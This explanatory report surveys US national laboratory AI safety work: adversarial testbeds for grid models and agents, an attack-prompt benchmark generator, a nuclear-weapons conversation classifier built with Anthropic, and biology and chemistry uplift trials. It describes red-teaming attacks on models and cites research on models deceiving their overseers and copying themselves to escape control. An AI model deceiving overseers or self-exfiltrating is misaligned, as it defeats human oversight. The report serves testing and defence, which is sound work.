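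Sandia National Laboratories lists "trusted AI" as a research theme in *Artificial Intelligence at Sandia*. Its researchers have proposed a scale for describing how much evidence there is that an AI system deserves trust. The scale's five parts are how well the developers have characterized performance; how well they have measured bias and robustness; transparency; safety and security; and usability. The researchers tried it on ChatGPT, for high-consequence questions in nuclear science, and on PhaseNet, a set of models for working out what caused a seismic event. They intend people to read the scale alongside a model's accuracy figures. For example, a seismic model might be right 95 percent of the time and still do badly on transparency, and an analyst who has to tell an earthquake from an explosion would want to know both.

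Sandia and Idaho National Laboratory also organized a September 2026 workshop on formal methods for AI, according to GovEvents' *Sandia National Laboratories*. Engineers use formal methods to prove mathematically that software meets a specification. These methods work well for an aircraft controller with precise rules but are much harder to apply to a language model, because nobody can write a full specification of a good answer.

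Pacific Northwest National Laboratory launched its Center for AI in December 2023. One of the center's aims is to verify that models for the power grid and other critical infrastructure are reliable and accurate (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2024). To run a grid more efficiently, the laboratory has developed a "gray box" method that builds physical knowledge into a neural network, such as the rule that the power flowing into a junction must equal the power flowing out. A model with this rule built in is less likely to break it in unusual conditions than one that learns only from data. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2023) also listed training staff and using AI in the laboratory's daily operations among the center's interests.

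### Mjölnir and the power grid

The Department of Energy uses the word "testbed" for very different things. According to the department, the AI testbeds at seven laboratories are mainly computers for trying out new kinds of chips, ranging from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes. Sandia, for example, has a board with 48 chips that imitate neurons. Some testbeds are open to outside researchers, while others require a joint project.

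Livermore and CESER built Mjölnir specifically to test AI models that help with energy operations, planning and grid management. They launched it on 14 April 2026. Its intended users include electric utilities, grid operators, technology vendors, research institutions and other laboratories.

A user uploads her own model to the testbed and chooses from a variety of adversarial tests, which imitate attempts to manipulate the model or extract private information from it. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), the results cover how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, how likely it is to expose sensitive or proprietary data, and how well it performs when something else has failed or an attacker has already compromised it. The user can watch and measure the effects of an attack. If she uploads several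 models, she can see which is the most robust and by what margin, but each model must be tested with the same attacks at the same strength for the comparison to be fair.

Suppose a utility wants a model that recommends how to reroute power when a line is close to overloading. It has two candidates, Alder and Birch, and runs each through 1,000 cases of every test. (The models and all the numbers are invented.)

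| Result per 1,000 cases | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations on normal data | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong recommendations under attack | 390 | 120 |
| Attempts that extract private customer data | 30 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations when some sensors fail | 160 | 90 |

Alder performs better than Birch under normal conditions, but under attack it makes more than three times as many mistakes as Birch.

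The choice depends on how often the utility expects an attack. If attackers interfere with 2 percent of decisions, Alder makes about 27 mistakes per 1,000 decisions (0.98 × 20 + 0.02 × 390) and Birch makes about 51. Birch would make fewer mistakes only if attackers interfered with more than 10 percent of decisions.

But mistakes under attack are probably worse than ordinary ones, because the attacker chooses their timing and direction. If each one does as much harm as ten ordinary mistakes, Alder's total rises to 98 and Birch's to 73. With that weighting, Birch is the better choice whenever attackers interfere with more than about 1.1 percent of decisions.

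Birch also leaks customer data more often. The utility might be able to tolerate this if it limits who can query the model, but a model that sends power down the wrong line is harder to contain. Mjölnir can supply the numbers in the table, but the utility has to estimate the attack rate and the costs itself. The attack rate may also depend on which model it chooses, since a model known to be weak could attract attackers. Birch has only proved robust to the attacks in the test, and someone could invent a new one soon after.

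DOE has not said which attacks Mjölnir includes or published scores for any model. Some users also cannot upload the models they use. A utility, for example, can upload a forecasting model that it owns but not a chatbot that it rents access to, because the developer keeps the chatbot's files.

Three months later, Livermore and CESER extended Mjölnir to language models and to agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. They called the extension Stormbreaker. An agent's behavior depends on its underlying model, instructions, tools and environment, and on the user's prompts. Ordinary benchmarks change only the model, so a good score may mean little once a utility installs the agent with different tools.

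Stormbreaker offers two types of experiment, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026). In "configuration transfer", the tester changes one or more components and measures the effect. She might give an agent an additional tool and see whether it still diagnoses a fault correctly. In "limit discovery", she makes a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. She could start with one faulty sensor and add more until the agent can no longer locate the problem. Limit discovery is more useful to a grid operator than a passing result because it gives some idea of how close normal conditions are to the point of failure.

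Operators can also use Stormbreaker to find out how much an AI system would help someone attack a grid. Unlike Mjölnir's first version, Stormbreaker therefore covers both misuse and reliability.

CESER's AI-FORTS program, which handles inquiries about Stormbreaker, also pays for projects that use AI to protect the grid. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes an award to Sandia under the program. The Department of Energy announced in September 2026 that Sandia and CESER are using language models in a project called C2E2 to help utility staff detect a cyber attack and find its source. This work uses AI for security but does not show whether the language models themselves are safe. A utility would need something like Stormbreaker to find out whether an attacker could manipulate the model it uses to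 detect attacks.

### Language models as scientific assistants

The Office of Science laboratories have a different reason to test language models. Their researchers increasingly use the models to design experiments, analyze data and draft papers, and an attacker who manipulated one could cause false findings or unsafe recommendations. General safety tests may not reveal this, since their questions rarely require specialist knowledge.

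At Argonne, Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick (2026), in *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications*, propose a way of producing better tests. Developers often ask one AI model to invent attack prompts for a benchmark. That model has to be the scientific expert, the attacker and the judge at the same time, and these roles can conflict. Chaturvedi and colleagues divide the job among five agents:

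- An orchestration agent coordinates the work and consults human scientists about which weaknesses are realistic.
- A domain agent supplies scientific concepts and possible threats.
- An adversary agent writes the attack prompts.
- A refiner agent checks whether the prompts make scientific sense and helps to improve them.
- A quality control agent removes duplicates and tries the prompts on several language models.

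If a prompt is not good enough, the system returns it to the relevant agent with comments until it is fit for the benchmark. For example, a prompt might try to trick a chemistry assistant into recommending the wrong storage temperature for a compound. A chemist would ignore the test if the compound did not exist, and the refiner agent is meant to catch such errors.

The researchers also propose three layers of defense. Automated attacks test the system continuously, safety-trained models protect messages between agents, and an outer layer blocks external threats. They presented the work in June 2026 and were still building a prototype, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Making LLMs Safer for Scientific Applications*, so there is no evidence yet that five agents write better tests than one. The team also asks whether an adversary agent trained in one science would be useful in another,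 and how to keep the defenses from slowing down a system that people need in an emergency.

Los Alamos takes a simpler approach and asks models questions written by experts. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tests models on inertial confinement fusion, which produces fusion by compressing a small amount of fuel very quickly. A large group of the laboratory's scientists contributed questions to a "golden set", a collection used as a standard for judging answers. Few organizations could assemble such a group. The questions are available on request but are not posted online. This may help keep them out of the training data of future models, which could otherwise memorize the answers, but it also makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

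Expert questions test what a model knows about a subject such as fusion, and attack prompts test how easily it can be manipulated. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, so a laboratory that wants to rely on an AI assistant needs both tests.

### How much of this concerns frontier models?

DOE does not seem to publish its AI safety spending by type of model, so the best available guide is a list of projects.

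| Project | Laboratory | Money or main partner | Date | Models studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and trustworthy machine learning | Livermore | Laboratory's own fund | By 2022 | General machine learning |
| Center for AI Security Research | Oak Ridge | Homeland Security, Air Force and others | September 2023 | Image, language, satellite, cyber and autonomous systems |
| Center for AI, assurance work | Pacific Northwest | Not named | December 2023 | Grid and infrastructure models |
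| *Decoding Compressed Trust* | Livermore | Not named | 2024 | Language models |
| Lantern | Oak Ridge | Laboratory's own fund | February 2025 | Image models |
| Photon | Oak Ridge | Not named | March 2026 | Language models, among others |
| Five-agent benchmark generator | Argonne | Not named | March 2026 | Language models for science |
| Mjölnir | Livermore | CESER | April 2026 | Energy models |
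| Stormbreaker | Livermore | CESER | July 2026 | Language models and agents |
| DMD classifier | Oak Ridge, with others | NSF and Office of Science | August 2026 | Language models |
| Fusion questions | Los Alamos | DOE | October 2026 | Language models |

The older projects are mostly about specialized models, while most of the 2026 ones are about language models. However, a laboratory may use a language model that is much smaller than a frontier model and can run on its own computers. On this evidence, most of the laboratories' own safety research is still on specialized models and smaller language models. The laboratories study the newest commercial models mainly when testing for weapons knowledge, often together with the developer. For example, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced an AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group in 2024 alongside a partnership with OpenAI.

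The laboratories probably spend much less on this research than on using AI for science. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory leads ten projects in the first phase of the Genesis Mission, and its *AI at LLNL* describes them as applications of AI to subjects such as fusion, materials and biology. DOE's $293 million Genesis competition covers 26 challenges, including the cybersecurity of AI tools.

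### Alignment and loss of control

Published laboratory experiments on loss of control are hard to find. Some may exist in classified or less visible work, and a few researchers are interested in the subject. Bhavya Kailkhura's profile at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists "ML safety and alignment" among his subjects. But his team describes its goal as aligning models with scientific and national security objectives, which could mean little more than making them useful and reliable for the laboratory's work. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Begoli, at Oak Ridge, was looking into whether AI could pose major risks to humanity. The tools his center has released, however, are for finding weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

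*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a policy paper from Los Alamos, argues that a rogue AI could become a new kind of threat to the country. It cites research in which models deceived the people overseeing them, and tests by UK AISI of whether models could copy themselves to other computers. American defense planning assumes human enemies, and deterrence works only on an enemy that fears punishment. A program with copies on many machines might not be deterred by sanctions or even a military strike. The paper says that an uncontrollable AI may be unlikely in the near term, but that the government should prepare for one.

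They ask first for systematic monitoring, including a computer with no outside connection on which researchers could study rogue AI in realistic conditions. This would suit the laboratories, which already run isolated networks for weapons work. Making the conditions realistic would be difficult, because any test that depends on a model acting as if it were online would need a convincing imitation of the internet.

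Generous and colleagues also want more secrecy. Developers train models on public text that includes discussions of how to catch a misbehaving model, which they compare to handing an enemy one's war plans. The concern is reasonable, but outside researchers often find the flaws in a detection method after its inventors publish it, and secrecy would make that harder. Finally, they want trained response teams, with equipment already in place, in case a malicious AI escapes. They think all of these steps will need legislation.

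The paper ends with steps the NNSA laboratories could take immediately. They could explain AI threats to the government more clearly, change their working methods to make more use of AI, and build an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a large computing facility where AI agents would try to find military breakthroughs before an adversary does. The facility could also support national security evaluations. These immediate steps do not include the isolated computer for studying rogue AI or the response teams.

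## How do the laboratories test whether AI models help people build weapons?

A useful test of an AI model focuses on whatever currently stops people from building a given weapon. Some of the knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons is secret, so the NNSA has had people with clearances question Claude in a secure environment and judge its answers. Many of the methods of modern biology are public, but getting them to work by hand in the laboratory is harder, so Los Alamos had volunteers work in a real laboratory with ChatGPT. The largest biology trial and a new chemistry test come from outside the national laboratories.

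### How the NNSA and Anthropic built a nuclear classifier

The NNSA began its red-teaming in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, and Axios reported that the NNSA would test it as well, in a pilot program due to run until February 2025. Anthropic does not report what the testers got out of either model. It mostly describes the classifier that came next, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and benign, much as a spam filter sorts email.

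Both sides had information that they could not share. The NNSA knew which nuclear questions were dangerous, but a full explanation would have revealed classified facts. Anthropic had plenty of real conversations but had to protect its users' privacy. They got around this in five steps:

1. NNSA staff used what they had learned from a year of red-teaming to write a list of risk indicators. These are signs that a conversation is about developing a weapon, as opposed to nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it.
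2. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from example prompts supplied by the NNSA, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign.
4. It ran them through the classifier and sent the NNSA the results.
5. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic made changes in response, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

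This method works because a label reveals much less than an answer. A physicist with a clearance is not allowed to tell Anthropic whether a claim about weapon design is correct, but she can mark a prompt as concerning, which indicates its subject without confirming any claim in it. Labels still carry some risk, since a long list of borderline cases could show which subjects worry weapons experts most. The NNSA presumably considered this when it chose what to share.

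The method also limits the classifier to detecting questions about weapon design. Anthropic still needs the NNSA's testers to find out whether Claude's answers would work.

### What the test results show

In the test, the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons prompts and labeled the other 5.2 percent benign. It raised no false alarms, and 96.2 percent of its labels were correct overall. In *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Axios originally described the errors as benign conversations labeled harmful, but later corrected the article.

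Anthropic says only that it tested the classifier on "hundreds" of prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300. Neither source gives the number of benign prompts, which is needed to judge how well the test measured false alarms, but the published percentages allow an estimate. The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts and made no other errors. Since its overall error rate was 3.8%, about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful (0.038 / 0.052). A set of 300 prompts would therefore contain about 81 benign prompts and 219 harmful ones, of which the classifier would have missed about 11.

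A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7 percent of benign prompts would still have about a 5 percent chance of producing no false alarms in 81 tries, so this result does not establish that the false-alarm rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n benign prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives an upper limit for p of approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For n = 81, the limit is 3.7 percent. The exact number of benign prompts could be somewhat different because Anthropic rounded its percentages and FedScoop says "more than" 300, but the limit stays between about 3 and 4 percent.

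That limit also holds only if the test prompts resemble what people really ask, and artificial prompts tend to be clearer than real conversations. Anthropic does not say whether the final figures come from fresh prompts or from ones it had already used to guide its revisions. If it reused prompts, the classifier probably does somewhat worse on new ones.

### Why a few percent matters

Most people who ask a chatbot about nuclear subjects are presumably students, engineers or people following the news. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Claude handles one million conversations on nuclear subjects and that one in 10,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon. At the published detection rate, the classifier would find about 95 of those 100 attempts. The number of benign conversations it would wrongly flag, out of the other 999,900, depends on its false positive rate, which nobody has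 published.

| False-alarm rate | False flags | Real cases flagged | Share of flags that are real | Benign prompts needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 36,996 | 95 | 0.3% | 81 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% | 30,000 |

If the false-alarm rate were 3.7 percent, the highest rate compatible with the test, only one flag in 390 would be real. The true rate may be far lower, but Anthropic would need to test tens of thousands of benign prompts, with no false alarms, to show that about half the flags are real. The share of flags that are real also depends heavily on how common misuse is. If one conversation in 100 were concerning, about a fifth of the flags would be real even at the 3.7 percent rate.

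Anthropic has since run the classifier on a percentage of real Claude traffic, where it raised false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, then examined groups of flagged conversations together and correctly classified these as harmless.

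This second stage could solve much of the base-rate problem. Suppose it clears 99 of every 100 false flags and keeps all the real ones. In the worst case above, the 36,996 false flags would fall to about 370, and roughly one in five of the remaining 465 flags would be real. A small team could read that many conversations. However, the second stage could clear a real case, and Anthropic has not published how often it makes mistakes.

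Anthropic reports one example of the classifier working in use. Some of the company's own red-teamers sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of routine testing, and the classifier flagged them. The red-teamers did not know about the classifier, which made this a fairer test than if they had. But Anthropic does not say how many prompts they sent, and deliberately concerning prompts may be easier to catch than prompts from someone trying to look innocent.

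### Is the classifier worth having?

The classifier may guard against a kind of help that few people could use, because information may not be the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), though about biology, notes that governments can limit nuclear threats by controlling fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium in a bomb. A terrorist group with a good design still can't build a weapon without this material, and a government with its own enrichment plant probably also has its own physicists.

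Anthropic responds that nuclear conversations are rare but the stakes are very high, which is a reasonable argument for a filter that takes few resources to run. The filter might also be relevant to fissile material, because making it also involves secret steps that a model could conceivably help with. It is unclear how much of this process the NNSA's indicators cover.

The classifier also missed 5.2 percent of harmful prompts. Somebody with a serious weapons project would need many conversations, which gives the classifier many chances to catch them, but those chances are not independent. Someone whose first question gets past the classifier will probably phrase the next one in a similar way. Three conversations in a row are therefore likely to escape notice more often than once in 7,000 attempts, which is the approximate rate if each had an independent 5.2 percent chance. The classifier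 is also likely to catch careless people more often than careful ones.

A careful person could also use a different company's model. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. Even if every member did so, people could still download models that run without such a filter. The classifier makes Claude harder to misuse, but its effect on the overall risk depends on which other models are available.

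### The Los Alamos experiment

Biology has no equivalent of fissile material. Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos point out that biological threats can be grown from natural material with common equipment, and they think practical skill is one of the main barriers for a beginner. Most earlier studies tested whether AI helped people write a plan, not whether they could carry it out. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary on their work, similarly criticizes most discussion of AI in biology for treating uplift as a benchmark score.

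In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI announced a study of practical laboratory skills. According to Los Alamos, it would measure how well GPT-4o helped experts carry out and troubleshoot a safe procedure. The experts would be able to show the model their workbench and talk with it, and OpenAI also described vision and voice as central to the project.

The finished study was different. In early trials, volunteers found the spoken and video instructions distracting and mostly relied on text. The model also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The researchers then switched to ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model, with typed prompts and encouraged participants to use its "deep research" mode. This largely solved the red-button problem, but the answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down. The participants were 10 Los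 Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory, rather than experts.

The researchers randomly assigned five people to use only the internet and five to use the internet and o1. Everyone had to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. On the first day, they put a ring of DNA carrying the proinsulin gene into the bacteria. On the second day, they grew the altered bacteria and switched on the gene, and on the third, they prepared a sample. The laboratory then used mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, to check whether the sample contained proinsulin. People who failed could try a second time.

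| Result | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The group with o1 did better on every measure, but with only 10 people this is very weak evidence that o1 helped. If o1 made no difference and the same seven people would have finished the task in either group, random assignment would still put four or more of them in the o1 group half the time. The probability for confirmed proinsulin is also one half. Even the apparently large gap on the first attempt would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

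When participants got stuck, an expert gave them brief guidance so that each could get through as much of the procedure as possible. This helped identify where people struggle, but the results do not show what either group could have done without the expert.

Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the study a pilot and describe the results as "consistent with" uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory is less careful in its own summary, where it writes that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". The study showed that researchers can run such an experiment safely at a national laboratory, and its observations about equipment are useful. But it provides almost no evidence about the size of any uplift.

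The laboratory paid for the work from its own research fund. OpenAI provided access to the models, and two of its staff gave technical help. A developer that supplies the model can influence which version the researchers test, but this is better than having the developer also pay for the study.

### How to design an uplift study

The procedure turned out to be too easy. If most people in the internet group succeed, AI has little room to improve on their results, and a study could miss uplift. Romero-Severson and colleagues call this low resolving power. They suggest making a task harder by limiting the time or mislabeling some samples, so that participants have to work out what went wrong.

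They also recommend dividing the procedure into segments that everyone attempts, including people who failed the previous one. In the Los Alamos study, anyone who failed on the second day of an attempt could not go on to the third. Only four people reached the final stage on the first attempt, so the researchers learned little about whether o1 helps with it.

More controversially, they advise researchers to give up on statistical significance. They argue that people differ so much in ability and motivation that a study should instead describe in detail what participants do with the AI. Recording which mistakes people make, and when, could help a developer decide which answers a safeguard should block. For example, they suggest that a model could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. That could stop some malicious beginners, but it would also inconvenience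 many students.

Descriptive studies, however, cannot show how much more dangerous a model makes people, which is what a government is likely to ask. Measuring that requires a comparison with enough participants to distinguish uplift from chance. Romero-Severson and colleagues agree that larger studies are better. As a rough guide, they suggest 100 people in the AI group if the concern is a success that happens about 1 percent of the time. Even with 100 people, there is a 37 percent probability that none would succeed (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). By the rule of three, the AI group would need about 300 people for a 95 percent probability of at least one success.

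### The trial with 153 novices

Two months later, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger study, a randomized trial with 153 participants at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most of the researchers worked at an organization called Active Site, and the funders included the Frontier Model Forum.

The participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, but 76 had AI tools blocked, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added when they came out that August. The trial tested the models with the developers' safety classifiers turned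 off.

Participants had five tasks, which together imitated the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They began with a test of accurate measuring, followed by three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy. The final task was measuring RNA. Unlike at Los Alamos, nobody helped participants with the science. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

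Before the trial began, the researchers decided that their main measure would be how many people completed all three core tasks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Both precautions make it harder for the researchers' hopes to influence the result.

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | P = 0.759 |
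| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | P = 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | P = 0.025 |

P is the chance that the AI group would do at least this well, compared with the internet group, if AI access made no difference. The main result is therefore no evidence of uplift, and the result for growing cells is suggestive. P for growing cells is below the usual threshold of 0.05 only among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. Leaving out the others weakens the comparison somewhat, because people may drop out for reasons connected with the help they were getting. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

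So few people completed the core tasks that the main comparison could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the rate the internet group achieved, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

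Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under this model, AI probably helps, but it could also slightly reduce success, and an effect much above 2.6 is unlikely. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6 percent of the internet group succeeded, this would mean that about 9 percent of people with AI would finish, and plausibly from 5 to 16 percent.

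The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. But it agrees with the data on partial progress. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the count as 16 of 17.) The steps within a task are not independent evidence, since anyone who completes the fifth step has also completed the first four. Still, a determined person could work for longer than the trial's eight weeks, so help with getting started could matter more to her than to a trial participant.

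### Why good answers did not lead to more success

The models in the trial do well on written biology tests, but they had only a small effect, partly because they frequently recommended incorrect sequences and reagents for the DNA task. The AI group ordered materials for that task sooner than the internet group, but because of these errors it was no more likely to order the right ones. Beginners often could not spot the errors, though an expert might have. The Los Alamos volunteers who looked for a red button had the same problem.

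Some skills are also easier to show than to describe, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

The participants also may not have used the models well. Everyone had four hours of training beforehand, and the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 percent of that group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. More practice might have helped. But people who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, which is some evidence that the others didn't just need to use it more.

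*LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026) found a far larger effect on biology tasks done on a computer. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners without it, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four tests with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so users were again not drawing on the models' full abilities.

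The two studies used different tasks and measures of success, so the ratios of 4.16 and 1.42 are not directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that most of the advantage models give beginners on written tasks does not carry over to laboratory work. If so, a government that relied only on written tests would overestimate what beginners can do with a model, at least with those from 2025.

The trial does not show that current models are safe, because they are more capable than those of mid-2025 and people have had another year to learn how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. They also tested beginners, whereas a trained biologist could spot more of a model's errors and might gain more from the correct answers. On the other hand, the trial provided an equipped laboratory and materials, and it let people practice the stages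 as separate tasks. Someone working alone would have to find the equipment and make all the stages work together.

### DualChem

The newest public test for chemistry is a benchmark called DualChem. Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, released it on 28 October 2026 as the first benchmark developed under its February 2025 CRADA with the NIST center. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

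DualChem has 600 questions on subjects including molecular design, the procedures for making substances and the handling of chemical information. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier chemistry benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, but Scale AI wanted realistic dual-use questions, whose answers could help someone make either a useful substance or a dangerous one. A model should clearly refuse a request to make a poison, but it is much harder to decide how it should handle a question that a student and a poisoner might both ask.

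The benchmark measures how accurately models answer, how serious they rate the potential for misuse, and whether they answer despite it. Scale AI ran about 30 frontier models on it. They typically answered about 50 percent of the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67 percent. Their ratings of how serious a question was often differed from the experts' ratings. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible dual use.

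That last finding is less alarming than it sounds, because most people who ask dual-use questions have good reasons, and a model that refused all such questions would be of little use to chemists. It is more worrying that the models did not seem to weigh risk against benefit. Madhu Sehwag, Scale AI's research lead, expected them to refuse high-risk, low-benefit questions more often than low-risk, high-benefit ones, but she found no such pattern. If that result holds up, developers could improve their safeguards by changing which questions the models refuse, without increasing the total number of refusals.

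Sehwag also said that her team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get. Uplift is how much more people can achieve with a model than without it. DualChem, a question benchmark, cannot measure this directly because it tests the models alone. A model that scores highly might still provide little uplift if anyone could answer the same questions with a search engine.

The score also does not measure whether someone could complete a whole procedure. For example, a procedure might have 10 steps, with any uncorrected error ruining the result, and a model might get each step right 67 percent of the time. If errors at different steps are independent, a person who follows the model exactly succeeds less than 2 percent of the time (0.67¹⁰). A person who notices and corrects half of the errors gets each step right 83.5 percent of the time and succeeds in about 16 percent of attempts, which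 makes them about nine times as likely to succeed with the same model. A laboratory trial is stronger evidence of what a real person could do because its result also reflects the user's skill and practical problems such as spills and faulty equipment.

Trials are slow, though, which is a serious disadvantage. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results, the models they had tested were at least six months old. By contrast, Scale AI could run 30 models on the same benchmark questions, and the NIST center can reuse the questions whenever a developer brings in a new model. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose combining the two methods by running a few large trials to find out exactly where AI helps or misleads people, then writing benchmark questions about those points. Nobody appears to have done this for chemistry, so researchers cannot yet say how much more dangerous a model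 that scores 67 percent is than one that scores 50 percent.

Scale AI keeps the test data private, so independent chemists cannot easily check whether the questions are good or the expected answers are right. Los Alamos also keeps its fusion questions private.

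## Who in the government tests which risks?

DOE and its laboratories lead the testing of AI models for nuclear weapons risks, and the NIST center, now CAISSI, leads most unclassified testing. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic spying and code-breaking agency, took on a central role in June 2026, when Trump gave its director the power to decide which models are good enough at hacking to qualify for a government review before release. The Department of Homeland Security has a smaller part in testing. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) mostly helps government offices, hospitals, banks and utilities protect their networks.

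The table shows the division of labor in December 2026, as far as public documents reveal it.

| Risk | Lead body | Setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | DOE, including the NNSA and the laboratories | Classified and unclassified | DOE–Commerce memorandum, 2024 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | NIST center | Unclassified | DOE–Commerce memorandum; the center's mandate |
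| Chemical and biological weapons | No stated lead; DOE performs tests | Classified | DOE–Commerce memorandum |
| Hacking, to decide which models qualify for review | NSA | Classified | Executive Order 14409, 2026 |
| Hacking, other tests | NIST center | Unclassified | The center's mandate |
| Autonomy and loss of control | NIST center, though its current mandate does not mention them | Unclassified | DOE–Commerce memorandum |
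| Backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' models | NIST center | Not stated | The center's mandate |
| Reliability and security of AI that national security agencies use | NSA and the director of national intelligence | Varies | Presidential memorandum NSPM-11, 2026 |

None of these arrangements requires a company to hand over an unreleased model. The presidents and department heads who set them up can tell agencies what to do but have much less power over AI developers.

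### The DOE–Commerce memorandum

The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Commerce Department, represented by NIST, is the most detailed public account of who does what. A DOE under secretary signed it on 22 July 2024 and NIST's director signed on 22 August. Clause 9 called for a joint announcement within 30 days, but the departments did not make one until 30 October.

The purpose, stated in Clause 3, is to work together on testing AI models, including open and proprietary frontier models, and on tools that reduce their risks. Clause 5 divides up the work. DOE intends to lead nuclear and radiological tests, both classified and unclassified. It also intends to "perform" both classified and unclassified chemical and biological tests, but Commerce leads the unclassified ones and the clause names no lead for the classified ones. The Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce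 Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) names classified chemical and biological evaluations as a key focus, so DOE presumably expected to do many of them.

DOE also offers Commerce the use of its supercomputers and classified cloud testbeds. It promises only its "best effort within existing processes", and the classified systems are open only to people with a clearance and a need to know. DOE may also share the findings of its classified tests with Commerce staff who meet those conditions. The NIST center could then consider those findings when dealing with the developer.

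Commerce intends to lead unclassified tests for chemical, biological, cyber, autonomy and loss of control threats. It also leads negotiations on behalf of both departments for access to AI companies' models, and puts DOE in touch with foreign governments and outside evaluators. A laboratory that wants to test an unreleased model would therefore normally get it through NIST. But clause 10 lets each department work with anyone else, and the NNSA already had its own arrangement with Anthropic.

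The laboratories are not parties to the agreement, and the NIST center cannot directly order one of them, such as Los Alamos, to run a test. Their staff take part at the direction of DOE or the NNSA, within the terms of the operating contracts, and NIST is supposed to work with DOE's program offices when it deals with the laboratories.

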